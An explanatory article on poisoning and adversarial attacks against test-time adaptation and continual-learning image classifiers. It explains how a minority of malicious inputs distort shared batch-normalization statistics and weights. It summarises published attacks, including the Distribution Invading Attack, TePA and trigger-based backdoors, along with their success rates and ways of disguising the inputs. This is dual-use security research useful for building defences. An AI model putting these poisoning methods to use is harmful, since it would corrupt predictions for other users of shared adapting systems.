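# Attacks on test-time adaptation and continual learning

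## What are test-time adaptation and continual learning, and what do they change about security?

Developers usually train a machine learning model by adjusting its numerical weights on a large dataset, then fix the weights and deploy it. Test-time adaptation and continual learning both make training and use less separate. Test-time adaptation (TTA) updates part of a deployed model on the unlabelled inputs it receives in use. Continual learning trains one model on a sequence of tasks or data streams while trying to keep what it learned earlier. In both cases, people outside the developer's control may supply some of the data and so gain some influence over a model that other people use.

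The large chatbots mostly do not update their weights in use. *Teaching AI to learn*, a journalist's article in Transformer from around the start of 2026, describes deployed frontier models as having frozen weights, and explains that when a chatbot appears to remember a user, the software has fetched notes from a separate database. The article calls this fortunate for now, because hostile users could otherwise steer a model towards racist output just by giving it feedback. Test-time adaptation comes from image recognition, where the case for updating a model in use is much stronger.

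### Distribution shift

A classifier trained on clear, neatly cropped photographs of traffic signs may misread a stop sign on a snowy road, where the sign has white flecks across it and less contrast. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2023) uses traffic signs in bad weather as its example. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, 2020) gives two others, X-ray images from an unfamiliar machine and dirt on a factory camera. These changes usually last for many images in a row, which gives a model the chance to adapt.

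Researchers measure the damage on two standard benchmarks, ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by applying 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog, frost and JPEG compression, to the validation images of ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes. Each corruption comes at five severities, which makes 75 damaged versions of the validation set. CIFAR-10-C does the same to a collection of small images in ten classes. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, classifies about 76% of clean ImageNet images correctly, but Schneider and colleagues measured its average accuracy on ImageNet-C at 39.2%.

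These benchmarks measure average-case damage, the problem TTA's designers were working on. Hendrycks and Dietterich distinguish this from adversarial robustness, which concerns the worst small change someone could tailor to a particular classifier.

### Test-time adaptation, step by step

The simplest form of TTA changes only the network's batch normalization (BN) layers, which rescale the activations, the intermediate numbers inside the network. For an activation $x$ in one channel, a BN layer computes

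$$\hat{x} = \frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}, \qquad x' = \gamma\hat{x}+\beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the channel's mean and variance, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are a scale and a shift learned in training. Ordinary deployment uses a fixed $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ from the training data, so each prediction is independent of the rest of the batch, as Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*. But foggy images produce activations in a different range, which the training statistics no longer centre. The paper proposes recomputing $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ on each test batch, which requires no labels or gradient steps. Schneider and colleagues found that the same change raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 50.7%.

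Small batches give noisy estimates, so Schneider and colleagues also blend old and new statistics:

$$\bar{\mu} = \frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_s + \frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_t$$

with the same rule for the variance. The batch holds $n$ test inputs, $\mu_s$ comes from training, $\mu_t$ comes from the batch, and $N$ sets how many inputs the training statistics count for. They suggest an $N$ between 8 and 128 for batches of fewer than 32. They chose the number for accuracy, but it also caps how far one batch can move the normalization.

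Entropy minimization goes a step further and changes learned weights. Entropy measures how spread out a prediction is. With two classes, a 50–50 prediction has an entropy of 0.69, and a 90–10 prediction has one of 0.33. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, observed that low-entropy predictions are more often right and that heavier corruption raises entropy, so they used entropy as a training signal that needs no labels. For a batch of $B$ inputs and $C$ classes, the loss is

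$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{c=1}^{C} p(c \mid x_i)\,\log p(c \mid x_i)$$

where $p(c \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the model gives to class $c$ for input $x_i$. Tent recomputes $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ from the batch, outputs its predictions, and then takes one gradient step that lowers the loss by changing $\gamma$ and $\beta$, which make up less than 1% of the parameters. Because the step follows the prediction, it affects only the next batch. Wang and colleagues tune shared parameters over a whole batch for a reason: on a single input the loss has a trivial solution, which is to put all probability on the class already in front.

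Pseudo-labelling uses a similar signal. It treats the model's own prediction as the correct label, often only when the prediction passes a confidence threshold, and trains the model towards it. In the original Tent experiments, error at the worst severity of CIFAR-10-C was 40.8% without adaptation, 17.3% with recomputed BN statistics, 15.7% with pseudo-labels and 14.3% with Tent.

Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) found a similar pattern with a different network in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*. At the same severity, accuracy was 56.49% without adaptation, 79.56% with recomputed statistics and 81.42% with Tent. So about 23 of the 25 points came from the BN step, which also makes the predictions in a batch depend on one another. Each method they tested did worse than the unadapted model in 6 or 7 of the 75 conditions, mostly mild ones where that model already had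 at least 90% accuracy. Confidence can also be a poor guide when a model starts out badly wrong. Wang and colleagues report that Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8% on a hard shift from handwritten digits to house numbers.

Test-time training (TTT) is an older, related method that takes gradient steps on a self-supervised objective, or a small supplied one, before the model answers. In the original image version, as Cong and colleagues describe it, developers train a network both to classify an image and to predict how far it has been rotated. The rotation task needs no human labels, so the network can continue training on it with each test image, updating the features that both tasks share. Language-model researchers now use the same name for models that update on a prompt.

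### Resetting, or carrying changes forward

After an update, the operator can either return the model to its original weights before the next input or batch (episodic adaptation) or continue from the updated weights (continual adaptation). Cong and colleagues concentrate on the continual form of TTT because it performs much better than resetting the model for every input.

Carrying changes forward can degrade a model even when nobody is attacking it. Wrong predictions become training targets, the model grows more confident in them, and errors accumulate. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) describes the end point as model collapse, where the model assigns nearly every input to a few classes. Whether collapse occurs depends on the stream of inputs. Guha Majumdar and Saha saw no sign of it over 256 batches without a reset, but Lim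 and colleagues use much longer benchmarks designed to provoke it.

Several repairs exist. *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2022) introduced CoTTA, which averages predictions to make the targets more reliable and restores a small random part of the weights to their original values during adaptation. *RDumb* (2023) resets the whole model at fixed intervals. In its experiments, this crude rule adapted faster than a penalty against collapse. Lim and colleagues reset only when predictions concentrate in fewer classes than usual, starting with the layers nearest the output, where corruption tends to begin.

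### Continual learning

In continual learning, the developer trains the model deliberately, and usually with labels. *Adversarial Targeted Forgetting in Regularization and Generative Based Continual Learning Models* (Umer and Polikar, 2021) uses handwritten digits at five different rotations and treats each rotation as one task. A network that learns the second rotation without precautions tends to lose accuracy on the first. This loss of earlier skills is called catastrophic forgetting, and it happens because gradients from the new data overwrite weights that the old skills depended on. Only the inputs change between the rotated-digit tasks, but some task sequences also add new classes, which is harder. According to *Transformer*, researchers first saw catastrophic forgetting in tiny models more than 35 years ago, and large language models still suffer from it.

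The remedies fall into three families, which developers often combine.

**Penalties on changing important weights.** *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) introduced the best-known method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC). After the model has learned task A, it trains on task B with an extra term in the loss, which *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) writes as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta^*_{A,i})^2$$

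$\mathcal{L}_B$ is the ordinary loss on task B, $\theta_i$ is the current value of weight $i$, $\theta^*_{A,i}$ is its value at the end of task A, and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of the penalty. $F_i$ measures how much the weight mattered for task A. It comes from the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, and *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) gives the usual estimate:

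$$F_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta_i}\log p(y\mid x,\theta)\right)^2\right]$$

the average squared sensitivity of the model's log-probability to that weight. If $F_i$ is near zero the weight can move freely; if one weight has a hundred times the $F_i$ of another, the same movement costs a hundred times as much. The quadratic shape comes from approximating what task A revealed about the weights by a bell curve around $\theta^*_A$, with $F_i$ as its precision. Some TTA methods have borrowed the penalty to keep a deployed model near its original state, among them EATA, a filtered variant of Tent that Guha Majumdar and Saha also tested.

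**Replay** mixes old examples into the new training data. The learner can store a few real examples or train a second model to generate imitations. In the generative versions that Umer and Polikar study, the previous classifier labels the imitations, so these methods also use pseudo-labels.

**Added-parameter methods** keep the main model fixed and give each task its own small set of weights, such as an adapter or a learned prompt, which is a short list of trainable numbers fed in with the input. LoRA, the most common kind of adapter, adds small trainable layers to the frozen ones. *FOREVER* (2026) notes that these methods need extra memory or need to know which task each input belongs to.

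Continual learning for language models has moved away from penalties. The survey *Continual Learning for Generative AI* (2025) finds that the dominant methods add parameters or replay old data, and attributes the limited use of penalties to difficulties with tuning and stability. *SuRe* (2025) reports that even replaying a random sample of old data consistently beat EWC on its two benchmarks.

### Evasion, poisoning and the line between them

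Security researchers distinguish attacks by how the model uses the attacker's data. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that the model misclassifies it. The altered input is called an adversarial example, and is typically a picture with changes too small for a person to notice. In a poisoning attack, the attacker supplies data that the model learns from, in order to change its later behaviour. An untargeted attack lowers overall accuracy, while a targeted attack aims at particular inputs or classes. A backdoor is a targeted attack in which the model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger, which is a pattern the attacker chose. Umer and Polikar describe backdoors as a hybrid of poisoning and evasion, since the attacker poisons the model during training and then presents the trigger at test time.

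With a fixed model, the two need different kinds of access. Write the prediction for input $x_i$ as $f(x_i;\theta_0)$, where $\theta_0$ is the set of weights at release. No other user's input appears in that expression. Someone who can only submit inputs can therefore spoil only the predictions on those inputs, and reaching anybody else requires a way into the training data. An adapting model replaces $\theta_0$ with

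$$\theta_t = \mathcal{A}(\theta_{t-1}, \mathcal{B}_t)$$

where $\mathcal{B}_t$ is the current batch and $\mathcal{A}$ is the update rule. Submitting an input is now also a way of supplying training data. In Tent there are two routes from one person's input to another's prediction. The BN statistics reach other inputs in the same batch, and the changes to $\gamma$ and $\beta$ reach later batches.

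A made-up example shows how one input can affect another in the same batch. Four inputs produce the activations 1, 2, 3 and 2 in some channel. Their mean is 2 and their standard deviation is about 0.71, so the third input's activation normalizes to about 1.4. If the sender of the fourth input instead submits one that produces 10, the mean becomes 4, the standard deviation becomes about 3.5, and the third activation normalizes to about −0.3. Many networks set negative values to zero in the next operation, so the third input loses this feature even though that input has not changed. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) bases its Distribution Invading Attack on this dependence.

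Poisoning a model at test time is harder than poisoning its training set in several respects. Cong and colleagues list four reasons: the model usually learns from each sample once instead of over many passes, honest users' inputs arrive in the same stream and dilute the poison, the updates change only some of the parameters, and a long run of odd queries may attract notice. A TTA attacker also cannot supply false labels, because TTA uses none, whereas an attacker on a continual learner often can, as in Umer and Polikar's experiments. Success rates from training-time poisoning are therefore a poor guide to success rates at test time.

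### What the attacker knows, and how far an update reaches

Papers roughly rank attackers by how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows the current model fully. A grey-box attacker knows part of it, often the initial weights. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs. A leaked copy of the released weights stays accurate if the model is fixed, but goes out of date as a deployed model adapts.

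The scale also leaves out many details. Wu and colleagues assume the attacker has white-box knowledge of the model just before it adapts and can read the benign inputs in the batch, as a malicious insider might. Cong and colleagues' attacker sees neither weights nor outputs, but knows roughly what the training data looked like. That is enough to train a surrogate model, a local imitation of the target, and use it to prepare inputs that may also work on the target. Umer and Polikar's attacker cannot see the parameters but can write to the training data.

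How much harm follows also depends on the scope of an update, meaning how long and for whom a weight change lasts.

| Scope | What happens to the change | Whom a malicious input can affect |
|---|---|---|
| One request | The system discards it after the answer | Only the person making that request |
| One session | It lasts until the conversation or stream ends | Later requests in that session |
| One user | The system keeps it, for example in a personal adapter | The same user's later sessions |
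| Everyone | It enters the shared weights | All later users, until a reset or a correction |

An update with a narrow scope can still do harm, since a user may submit a document or image that somebody else prepared. Recomputed BN statistics don't fit neatly into the table because they last for only one batch, but a server may fill that batch with inputs from many people. Wu and colleagues note that methods that adapt to one input at a time avoid this problem by keeping predictions independent, but usually perform worse.

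Freezing the weights blocks these routes only while the model is in service. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates adaptation in use from pipelines that save signals from deployment and train on them offline later. Fine-tuning the next version on user conversations is an example of such a pipeline. Malicious inputs can then affect every user of the next release, although the operator can filter the data first.

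## How can a few malicious inputs change the predictions on other people's inputs?

One person's input can affect another's prediction in two ways, through shared BN statistics and through shared weight updates. The two are sensitive to different kinds of input, and a small calculation for each shows why.

### Shared batch statistics

The earlier four-input example gave the attacker a quarter of the batch. Published experiments mostly use batches of 200, where a handful of malicious inputs is a far smaller share. Suppose that in one channel of the network the 190 benign activations have mean 0 and variance 1, and that the attacker's 10 inputs each produce an activation of 6. The batch statistics become

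$$\mu = \frac{190\cdot 0 + 10\cdot 6}{200} = 0.3, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{190\cdot 1 + 10\cdot 36}{200} - 0.3^2 = 2.66$$

which gives a standard deviation of 1.63. Without the attacker, a benign activation of 1.0 would have stayed at 1.0 after normalization. It now becomes (1.0 − 0.3)/1.63 = 0.43. A benign activation of 0.2 becomes −0.06, so the network can lose it in the same way as the third input's feature in the earlier example.

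The shift also differs from one benign input to another. An activation of 2.0 falls to 1.04, while an activation of −1.0 rises to −0.80. Differentiating the normalization formula shows where the difference comes from. If $\hat{x}_i$ is the normalized activation of a benign input, $a_j$ the raw activation of a malicious one, $\hat{a}_j$ its normalized value and $n$ the batch size, then

$$\frac{\partial \hat{x}_i}{\partial a_j} = -\frac{1}{n\sigma}\left(1 + \hat{x}_i\,\hat{a}_j\right)$$

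The 1 in the bracket comes from the moving mean, which affects all benign inputs equally. The product comes from the changing spread and depends on the benign input, so an attacker can use it to shift different inputs by different amounts. An attacker can manipulate only two numbers per channel, the mean and the variance, but a network has many channels in each BN layer and dozens of such layers, and a distortion in one layer feeds into the next. Because of the factor $1/n$, one malicious input has less effect in a larger batch. The effects of several malicious inputs add up when they move together, so their combined effect depends more on their share of the batch than on their number.

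*MedBN* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) proves that a single malicious value can move a mean by any amount. The normalized benign values stay bounded because the standard deviation grows too. If 5% of the batch has a very large value in a channel, every benign activation in that channel normalizes to about −0.23. At a malicious value of 100, for example, benign activations of 1.0 and −1.0 become −0.18 and −0.28. The channel then carries almost no information about the benign inputs. An attacker who only wants to do damage could use extreme values, but one who wants a particular wrong answer has to tune the values more carefully.

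This arithmetic simplifies real networks in two ways. An image produces one activation for each position in a feature map, and BN pools over both positions and inputs. The attacker chooses pixels rather than activations, so they cannot produce every combination of activations.

### Shared weights

Entropy minimization opens the second route. Take a model with two classes that gives each input a score $z$, called a logit, and turns it into a probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ for class 1. The score includes a bias $b$ that all inputs share, and adaptation updates only this bias. The entropy of a prediction changes with $z$ at the rate $-z\,p(1-p)$, so one gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ on the average entropy of $B$ inputs moves the bias by

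$$\Delta b = \frac{\eta}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} z_i\,p_i(1-p_i)$$

Inputs that the model assigns to class 1 push the bias up, and those it assigns to class 0 push it down. The strength of the push depends on the model's confidence. It is zero at $z=0$, where the prediction is evenly split, rises to 0.12 at $z=0.5$, and peaks at 0.22 near $z=1.5$, where the model gives class 1 a probability of about 82%. It then drops to 0.07 at $z=4$ and 0.015 at $z=6$, because a nearly certain prediction has little entropy left to remove. An attacker trying to move the bias would therefore send inputs that the model classifies with moderate confidence, but large, unusual activations distort the batch statistics most.

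The push from one batch is small. Suppose the pushes of 190 benign inputs cancel out and 10 malicious inputs each have $z=1.5$, which gives a push of 0.224. The average push is then 10 × 0.224 / 200, or about 0.011. With a learning rate of 0.001, the default in several of these methods, a plain gradient step moves the bias by about 0.00001. Adam, an optimizer that rescales gradients before each step, can move it by about 0.001. In either case the attacker needs many batches that push the bias in the same direction.

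Whether repeating the attack works depends on the benign inputs, whose pushes stop cancelling once the bias has moved. If half of them sit at $z=2$ and half at $z=-2$, they pull the bias back, and with 10 malicious inputs in every batch the drift stops at about 0.2, too little to change any benign input's class. If the benign inputs sit at 1 and −1 instead, their pushes add to the attacker's, and the bias keeps growing until the inputs at −1 change class. The boundary between the two cases is the peak near 1.5. In the second case the model would be unstable even without an attacker, which resembles the collapse that Lim and colleagues describe, and a small malicious push is enough to determine the direction of the drift.

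The example uses a single bias to represent all the values of $\gamma$ and $\beta$ in a network, and it assumes two classes, fixed BN statistics and an attacker who can place inputs at any logit. In the original version of Tent, each update affects only later batches. Wu and colleagues attack a version that updates the model before predicting, so the update can also affect the current batch.

### The Distribution Invading Attack

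Wu and colleagues designed the Distribution Invading Attack for a server that adapts to batches that mix the attacker's images with other people's. The attacker changes only the malicious images. They define three goals for the attack. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks one benign image and tries to make the model give it a chosen wrong label. An indiscriminate attack is meant to raise the error rate on all the benign images in the batch. A stealthy targeted attack has the same goal as a targeted attack, but is also meant to keep the predictions on the other benign images correct.

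The attacker expresses each goal as a loss $\mathbb{L}$ to minimize. For the targeted attack, $\mathbb{L}$ is the cross-entropy between the model's prediction on the target and the wrong label, which shrinks as the model gives that label more probability. For the indiscriminate attack, it is the negative of the ordinary classification loss on the benign images. For the stealthy attack, it is the targeted loss plus a weight $\omega$ times the ordinary loss on the remaining benign images.

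The difficulty is that the model adapts to whatever the attacker submits. If $X_{mal}$ is the set of malicious images and $X_B$ the whole batch including them, the attacker's problem is

$$\min_{X_{mal}} \; \mathbb{L}\big(f(\cdot\,;\theta^*(X_B))\big)$$

where the adapted model $\theta^*$ consists of three parts: the recomputed BN statistics $\theta'_{\mathcal{B}} = \{\mu(X_B), \sigma^2(X_B)\}$, the weights $\theta_{\mathcal{F}}$ that never change, and the weights that the adaptation method updates,

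$$\theta^*_{\mathcal{A}} = \arg\min_{\theta_{\mathcal{A}}} \; \mathcal{L}_{TTA}(X_B;\,\theta_{\mathcal{A}}, \theta'_{\mathcal{B}}, \theta_{\mathcal{F}})$$

Choosing the malicious pixels is a bilevel optimization problem, meaning that its objective depends on the solution to another optimization. Each change to the pixels alters how the model would adapt, so the attacker would have to simulate the adaptation at every step of the search and differentiate through it.

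Most of these methods take a single small gradient step per batch, which hardly changes $\theta_{\mathcal{A}}$, so the attacker can greatly simplify the problem by treating $\theta_{\mathcal{A}}$ as fixed. That leaves only the calculation of the mean and variance to simulate, and this is an explicit formula that can be differentiated directly. The attacker can then use projected gradient descent, the standard way of making adversarial examples, which changes the pixels in small steps that lower the loss and clips the result so that it remains a valid image.

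Wu and colleagues compared this shortcut with the full bilevel version. The success rates usually differed by less than one percentage point, and the full version took about ten times as much computing. With 10 malicious inputs per batch against Tent on ImageNet-C, the shortcut succeeded in 98.7% of trials and the full version in 98.4%. With the shortcut, the attacker also doesn't need to know which adaptation method the server runs. The full version could exploit the weight update but gained almost nothing from it, which is evidence that, within a single batch at the usual learning rate, nearly all of the attack's effect comes from the statistics. This is consistent with the tiny steps in the two-class example.

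The attack still requires white-box knowledge of the model and read access to every benign image in the batch. The search needs both because the mean and variance depend on all the images, and the targeted loss depends on the model's response to the target. As written, the indiscriminate and stealthy losses also use the benign images' correct labels. Later attacks relax some of these demanding assumptions.

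### How well the attack works

The experiments use batches of 200 images at severity 3, the middle level of corruption. The networks are a ResNet-26 for CIFAR-10-C and its 100-class version, CIFAR-100-C, and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-C. The six adaptation methods are recomputed BN statistics alone, Tent, and four forms of pseudo-labelling. Each batch is one trial, in which Wu and colleagues pick a random target image and a random label for it. There are 750 trials for each CIFAR benchmark and 375 for ImageNet-C. In the main experiments, the malicious images can look like anything, including obvious noise.

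| Benchmark | Malicious images out of 200 | Targeted success, lowest to highest of six methods |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 10 (5%) | 23.2–25.9% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 20 (10%) | 45.7–55.5% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 40 (20%) | 82.9–92.8% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 10 (5%) | 26.1–46.8% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 20 (10%) | 71.6–93.7% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 40 (20%) | 99.9–100% |
| ImageNet-C | 5 (2.5%) | 57.9–80.8% |
| ImageNet-C | 10 (5%) | 92.8–99.5% |
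| ImageNet-C | 20 (10%) | 100% |

An attacker who controls 5% of the batch almost always succeeds on ImageNet-C but fails about three times out of four on CIFAR-10-C, so a success rate on one benchmark is a poor guide to another. The experiments do not isolate the cause, but having more classes, or a model that makes more mistakes to begin with, seems to help the attacker. When the server only recomputed BN statistics, 20 malicious images succeeded 94% of the time on CIFAR-100-C and 55% on CIFAR-10-C, although both have the same image size and were tested with the same network design. Error without an attack was 35% on CIFAR-100-C, 11% on CIFAR-10-C and 48% on ImageNet-C. Image size may also contribute, since an ImageNet-C image has about 49 times as many pixels to adjust.

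The number of BN layers is a weaker explanation. Wu and colleagues first proposed that networks with more of them are easier to attack. This held with 40 malicious images on CIFAR-10-C, where the attack succeeded 79% of the time on VGG-19, which has 16 BN layers, and 93% of the time on ResNet-26, which has 28. But with 10 malicious images, the attack succeeded more often on VGG-19 (42%) than on ResNet-26 (26%). Wu and colleagues then limited the claim to cases with enough malicious data.

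Stronger corruption made the attack easier. Brightness, the corruption type that reduces model accuracy least, was the hardest to exploit. With 5 malicious images on ImageNet-C and recomputed statistics, the attack succeeded in 48% of trials under brightness and in all trials under defocus blur. Each type had only 25 trials, so these figures are rough, but the pattern is a problem for anyone running such a system because adaptation is most useful under heavy corruption.

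In every row of the table, the attack's success rate was highest, or tied for highest, against the method that only recomputes BN statistics. The gradient steps in the other five methods appear to undo some of the damage. When Wu and colleagues raised the learning rate fivefold, success against Tent with 5 malicious images on ImageNet-C fell from 75.7% to 52.0%. Part of that drop may occur because the attack assumes that the weights stay fixed, so it becomes less accurate as the steps get larger. With 20 malicious images, the rates stayed above 98% for every method.

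### Indiscriminate, stealthy and disguised attacks

The indiscriminate attack is measured by the error rate on benign images. With recomputed statistics, 40 malicious images per batch raised it from 10.7% to 28.0% on CIFAR-10-C and from 34.5% to 58.4% on CIFAR-100-C. On ImageNet-C, 20 malicious images were enough to raise it from 47.8% to 79.0%. Each percentage point of the batch that the attacker controlled added about three points of error on ImageNet-C, compared with roughly one on the CIFAR benchmarks. Wu and colleagues report that adaptation gains a little over 12 points on ImageNet-C, so the frozen model would probably have given people better answers under this attack.

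A targeted attack with many malicious images can also change other predictions, which might reveal the attack. The stealthy version reduces this side effect but succeeds less often. On CIFAR-10-C with 40 malicious images and recomputed statistics, a weight of $\omega = 0.1$ kept the loss of accuracy on the other benign images to about 2%, and the attack succeeded more than 75% of the time, down from 92.8%. The success rate fell much further on a Wide ResNet than on the other two networks.

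An attacker can also make the malicious images less conspicuous, for example by limiting how far each pixel may differ from an ordinary corrupted image. Under a limit of 8/255, which makes the change almost invisible, targeted attacks on ImageNet-C succeeded close to 100% of the time with 32 malicious images out of 200. With only 5 malicious images, the attacker needed a looser limit of 32/255 to match the unrestricted attack. So to hide the images, the attacker mostly needs to control a larger share of the batch.

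Attackers can also disguise malicious images with artificial weather. Wu and colleagues added artificial snow to clean images and placed 20 of them in batches of snowy photographs. The flakes fell at random positions, but the snow's intensity and direction were tuned for the attack. Success rates ranged from 60% to 68% across the six methods, and a similar attack with fog reached 72% to 84%, though these rates again come from few trials. A human reviewer would have little reason to pick out such images, because all the images in the batch are supposed to be snowy or foggy.

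### Replications and extensions

Park and colleagues repeated the attack at severity 5, the heaviest corruption, against seven adaptation methods. With recomputed BN statistics, the attack succeeded on CIFAR-10-C in 83.9% of trials when 40 of 200 images were malicious and in 21.6% when 10 were. On ImageNet-C, it succeeded in 97.8% of trials with 20 malicious images out of 200. These rates are slightly lower than the original ones despite the heavier corruption, but they confirm that the effect is large and that it differs between benchmarks. The attack succeeded far less often against methods that average statistics over time or blend them with those from training. A running average lowered the CIFAR-10-C rate to 18.2%.

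They also tested batches from 200 images down to 16, keeping the malicious share at about 20%. Attack success on CIFAR-10-C stayed between 84% and 88%, even though 20% of a 16-image batch is only about three images. This agrees with the derivative above, in which the attacker's influence depends on the malicious share of the batch. A small batch therefore does not by itself prevent the attack, and it may help an attacker who can submit only a few inputs.

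The same study extended the attack to semantic segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel of an image, as a driving system might to separate road from pavement. The model had learned from real street scenes and adapted to synthetic ones in batches of three images, one of them malicious. The attacker changed the label of a chosen pixel in a benign image in 69.2% of trials. When the attacker instead tried to degrade predictions overall, the average overlap between predicted and true regions fell from 25.4% to 17.1%. One image in three is a large share, but batches this small are common for such models because each image takes up a lot of memory.

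Both attacks described so far target one batch at a time. Park and colleagues also tested a cumulative version, with malicious images in every batch, which should show whether damage builds up in the weights. The targeted attack's success rate barely changed. For the indiscriminate attack on CIFAR-10-C, the error rate under Tent rose from 28.1% with a single attacked batch to 35.7%. The error rate with recomputed BN statistics also rose, from 31.0% to 35.3%, even though these statistics carry nothing from one batch to the next, so some other difference between the two set-ups must explain that increase. If that difference affects Tent equally, accumulated weight changes can explain only about 3 of Tent's 8 extra percentage points.

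Earlier targeted attacks also push benign inputs similar to the victim toward the target label, so that label appears suspiciously often. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) presents an attack designed to avoid this problem. The model should misclassify only inputs that carry a trigger, a pattern chosen by the attacker, such as a faint wave across the image or a patch in its corners. The trigger could reach another person's input through a sticker on a photographed object or through content the attacker supplied earlier.

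The attacker in this case cannot see anyone else's inputs and knows only the model's initial weights, so Nguyen and Nguyen simulate batches using the attacker's own images. They put the trigger on some images, leave others clean to stand in for other people's inputs, and adjust the rest until these make the model give the triggered images the target label. The adjusted images influence the triggered ones only through the shared mean and variance.

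Making the attack effective conflicted with keeping it inconspicuous. In 99.9% of the optimization steps, the change that helped one goal worked against the other. Adding the two goals together cut the success rate on CIFAR-10-C from 87% to 38%. Nguyen and Nguyen therefore gave priority to success and limited how far the stealth goal could pull the search away from it. This raised the success rate to 91%, and the distribution of predicted labels stayed close to that of an unattacked model.

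In the main tests, the attacker supplied half of each batch of 200 images. With the wave trigger, the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10-C ranged from 89.6% to 95.9% across five adaptation methods, compared with about 3% when nobody attacked. The average fell to about 60% when the attacker's share varied randomly between 10% and 50% from batch to batch, and to about 38% when it stayed mostly near 10%. In these tests, the attacker's images also had to be in the same batch as the triggered image, whereas a conventional backdoor is stored in the model's weights and works without them.

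### Adapting to one input at a time, and models without batch normalization

Some adaptation methods work on each input separately. MEMO, for example, makes several altered copies of a single image, such as cropped or recoloured versions, and adapts the model to those copies alone. If the operator restores the original weights $\theta_0$ before the next input, the prediction for input $x_i$ depends only on $x_i$ and $\theta_0$, as it does with a fixed model. Wu and colleagues left these methods out of their experiments for this reason. They attribute the usually higher accuracy of batch methods to the extra information a batch gives about the new conditions.

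This protection depends on resetting the weights after each input. If a method handles one input at a time but keeps its weight changes, it avoids shared batch statistics, but malicious inputs can still affect later predictions through the weights. Cong and colleagues' attack on the continual form of test-time training targets a model that keeps its updates in this way.

Many newer vision models, including most transformers, have no BN layers. They generally use layer normalization, which calculates a mean and variance within each input, so one person's input cannot shift the values used for another's. Such a model is still vulnerable if the operator updates its shared weights on the inputs it receives. Wu and colleagues note that to attack a model without BN, an attacker would have to simulate the weight update, which their shortcut skips. The networks they attacked all have BN layers, as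 do the ResNets in Nguyen and Nguyen's experiments, so the high success rates in both papers do not carry over to models without BN.

The two-class example suggests, roughly, that a single batch should have little effect there at the usual learning rates. An attacker would have to keep pushing the model in one direction while benign inputs arrive in the same stream. Higher learning rates or several gradient steps per batch would increase the effect of each malicious batch.

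## How much must the attacker know and control?

The Distribution Invading Attack requires the model's current weights and a view of everyone else's inputs, which few people outside the operator's own staff would have. Later attacks drop these requirements. In experiments with these attacks, attackers who could not see the current weights did almost as well as those who could. The attacker's share of the inputs mattered much more, and for some attacks it also mattered whether the attacker's inputs were in the same batch as the victim's.

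### Preparing inputs without seeing the model

In TePA, a test-time poisoning attack by Cong and colleagues, the attacker knows which adaptation method the service runs. The attacker cannot see the network's weights, outputs or design, and cannot tell how many inputs the model has already adapted to.

The attacker therefore does all the preparation offline, on a surrogate. This relies on transfer, meaning that a change to an image that raises one network's loss often raises the loss of another network trained on similar data. To attack Tent on a ResNet, Cong and colleagues prepared images on a VGG-11, which has a different design. They trained the surrogate on ImageNet photographs shrunk to the size of CIFAR images, so it shared no training data with the target. The search randomly resizes the image as it runs, which keeps the changes from fitting only the surrogate. No pixel could change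 by more than 32/255, about an eighth of its range.

The attack has to suit the adaptation method, and Cong and colleagues tested it on four. TTT trains shared features on rotation prediction, so the attacker alters an image until the surrogate misjudges its rotation at all four angles. When the target trains on that image, the update degrades the shared features. For Tent, the attacker alters images to raise the entropy of the surrogate's predictions. The attacker uses the same images against RPL, a pseudo-labelling method whose loss is less sensitive to wrong labels. DUA (dynamic unsupervised adaptation) takes no gradient steps, so the attacker needs no surrogate and adds random noise to the image.

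DUA handles one image at a time. It makes 64 altered copies, computes their BN mean $\mu_t$, and blends it into a running value:

$$\hat{\mu}_t = (1-m_t)\,\hat{\mu}_{t-1} + m_t\,\mu_t, \qquad m_t = 0.1 \times 0.94^{\,t} + 0.005$$

The variance follows the same rule. Unlike statistics that Tent recomputes for every batch, these carry over to later users.

In the paper's best-known result, which comes from this method, ten noisy images cut a ResNet-50's accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 images from 76.20% to 41.83%. The introduction attributes the drop to TTT, but the results section reports it for DUA. The 76.20% starting accuracy also matches DUA, which adapts an ordinary ResNet-50. The TTT version of the network starts at 65.20%.

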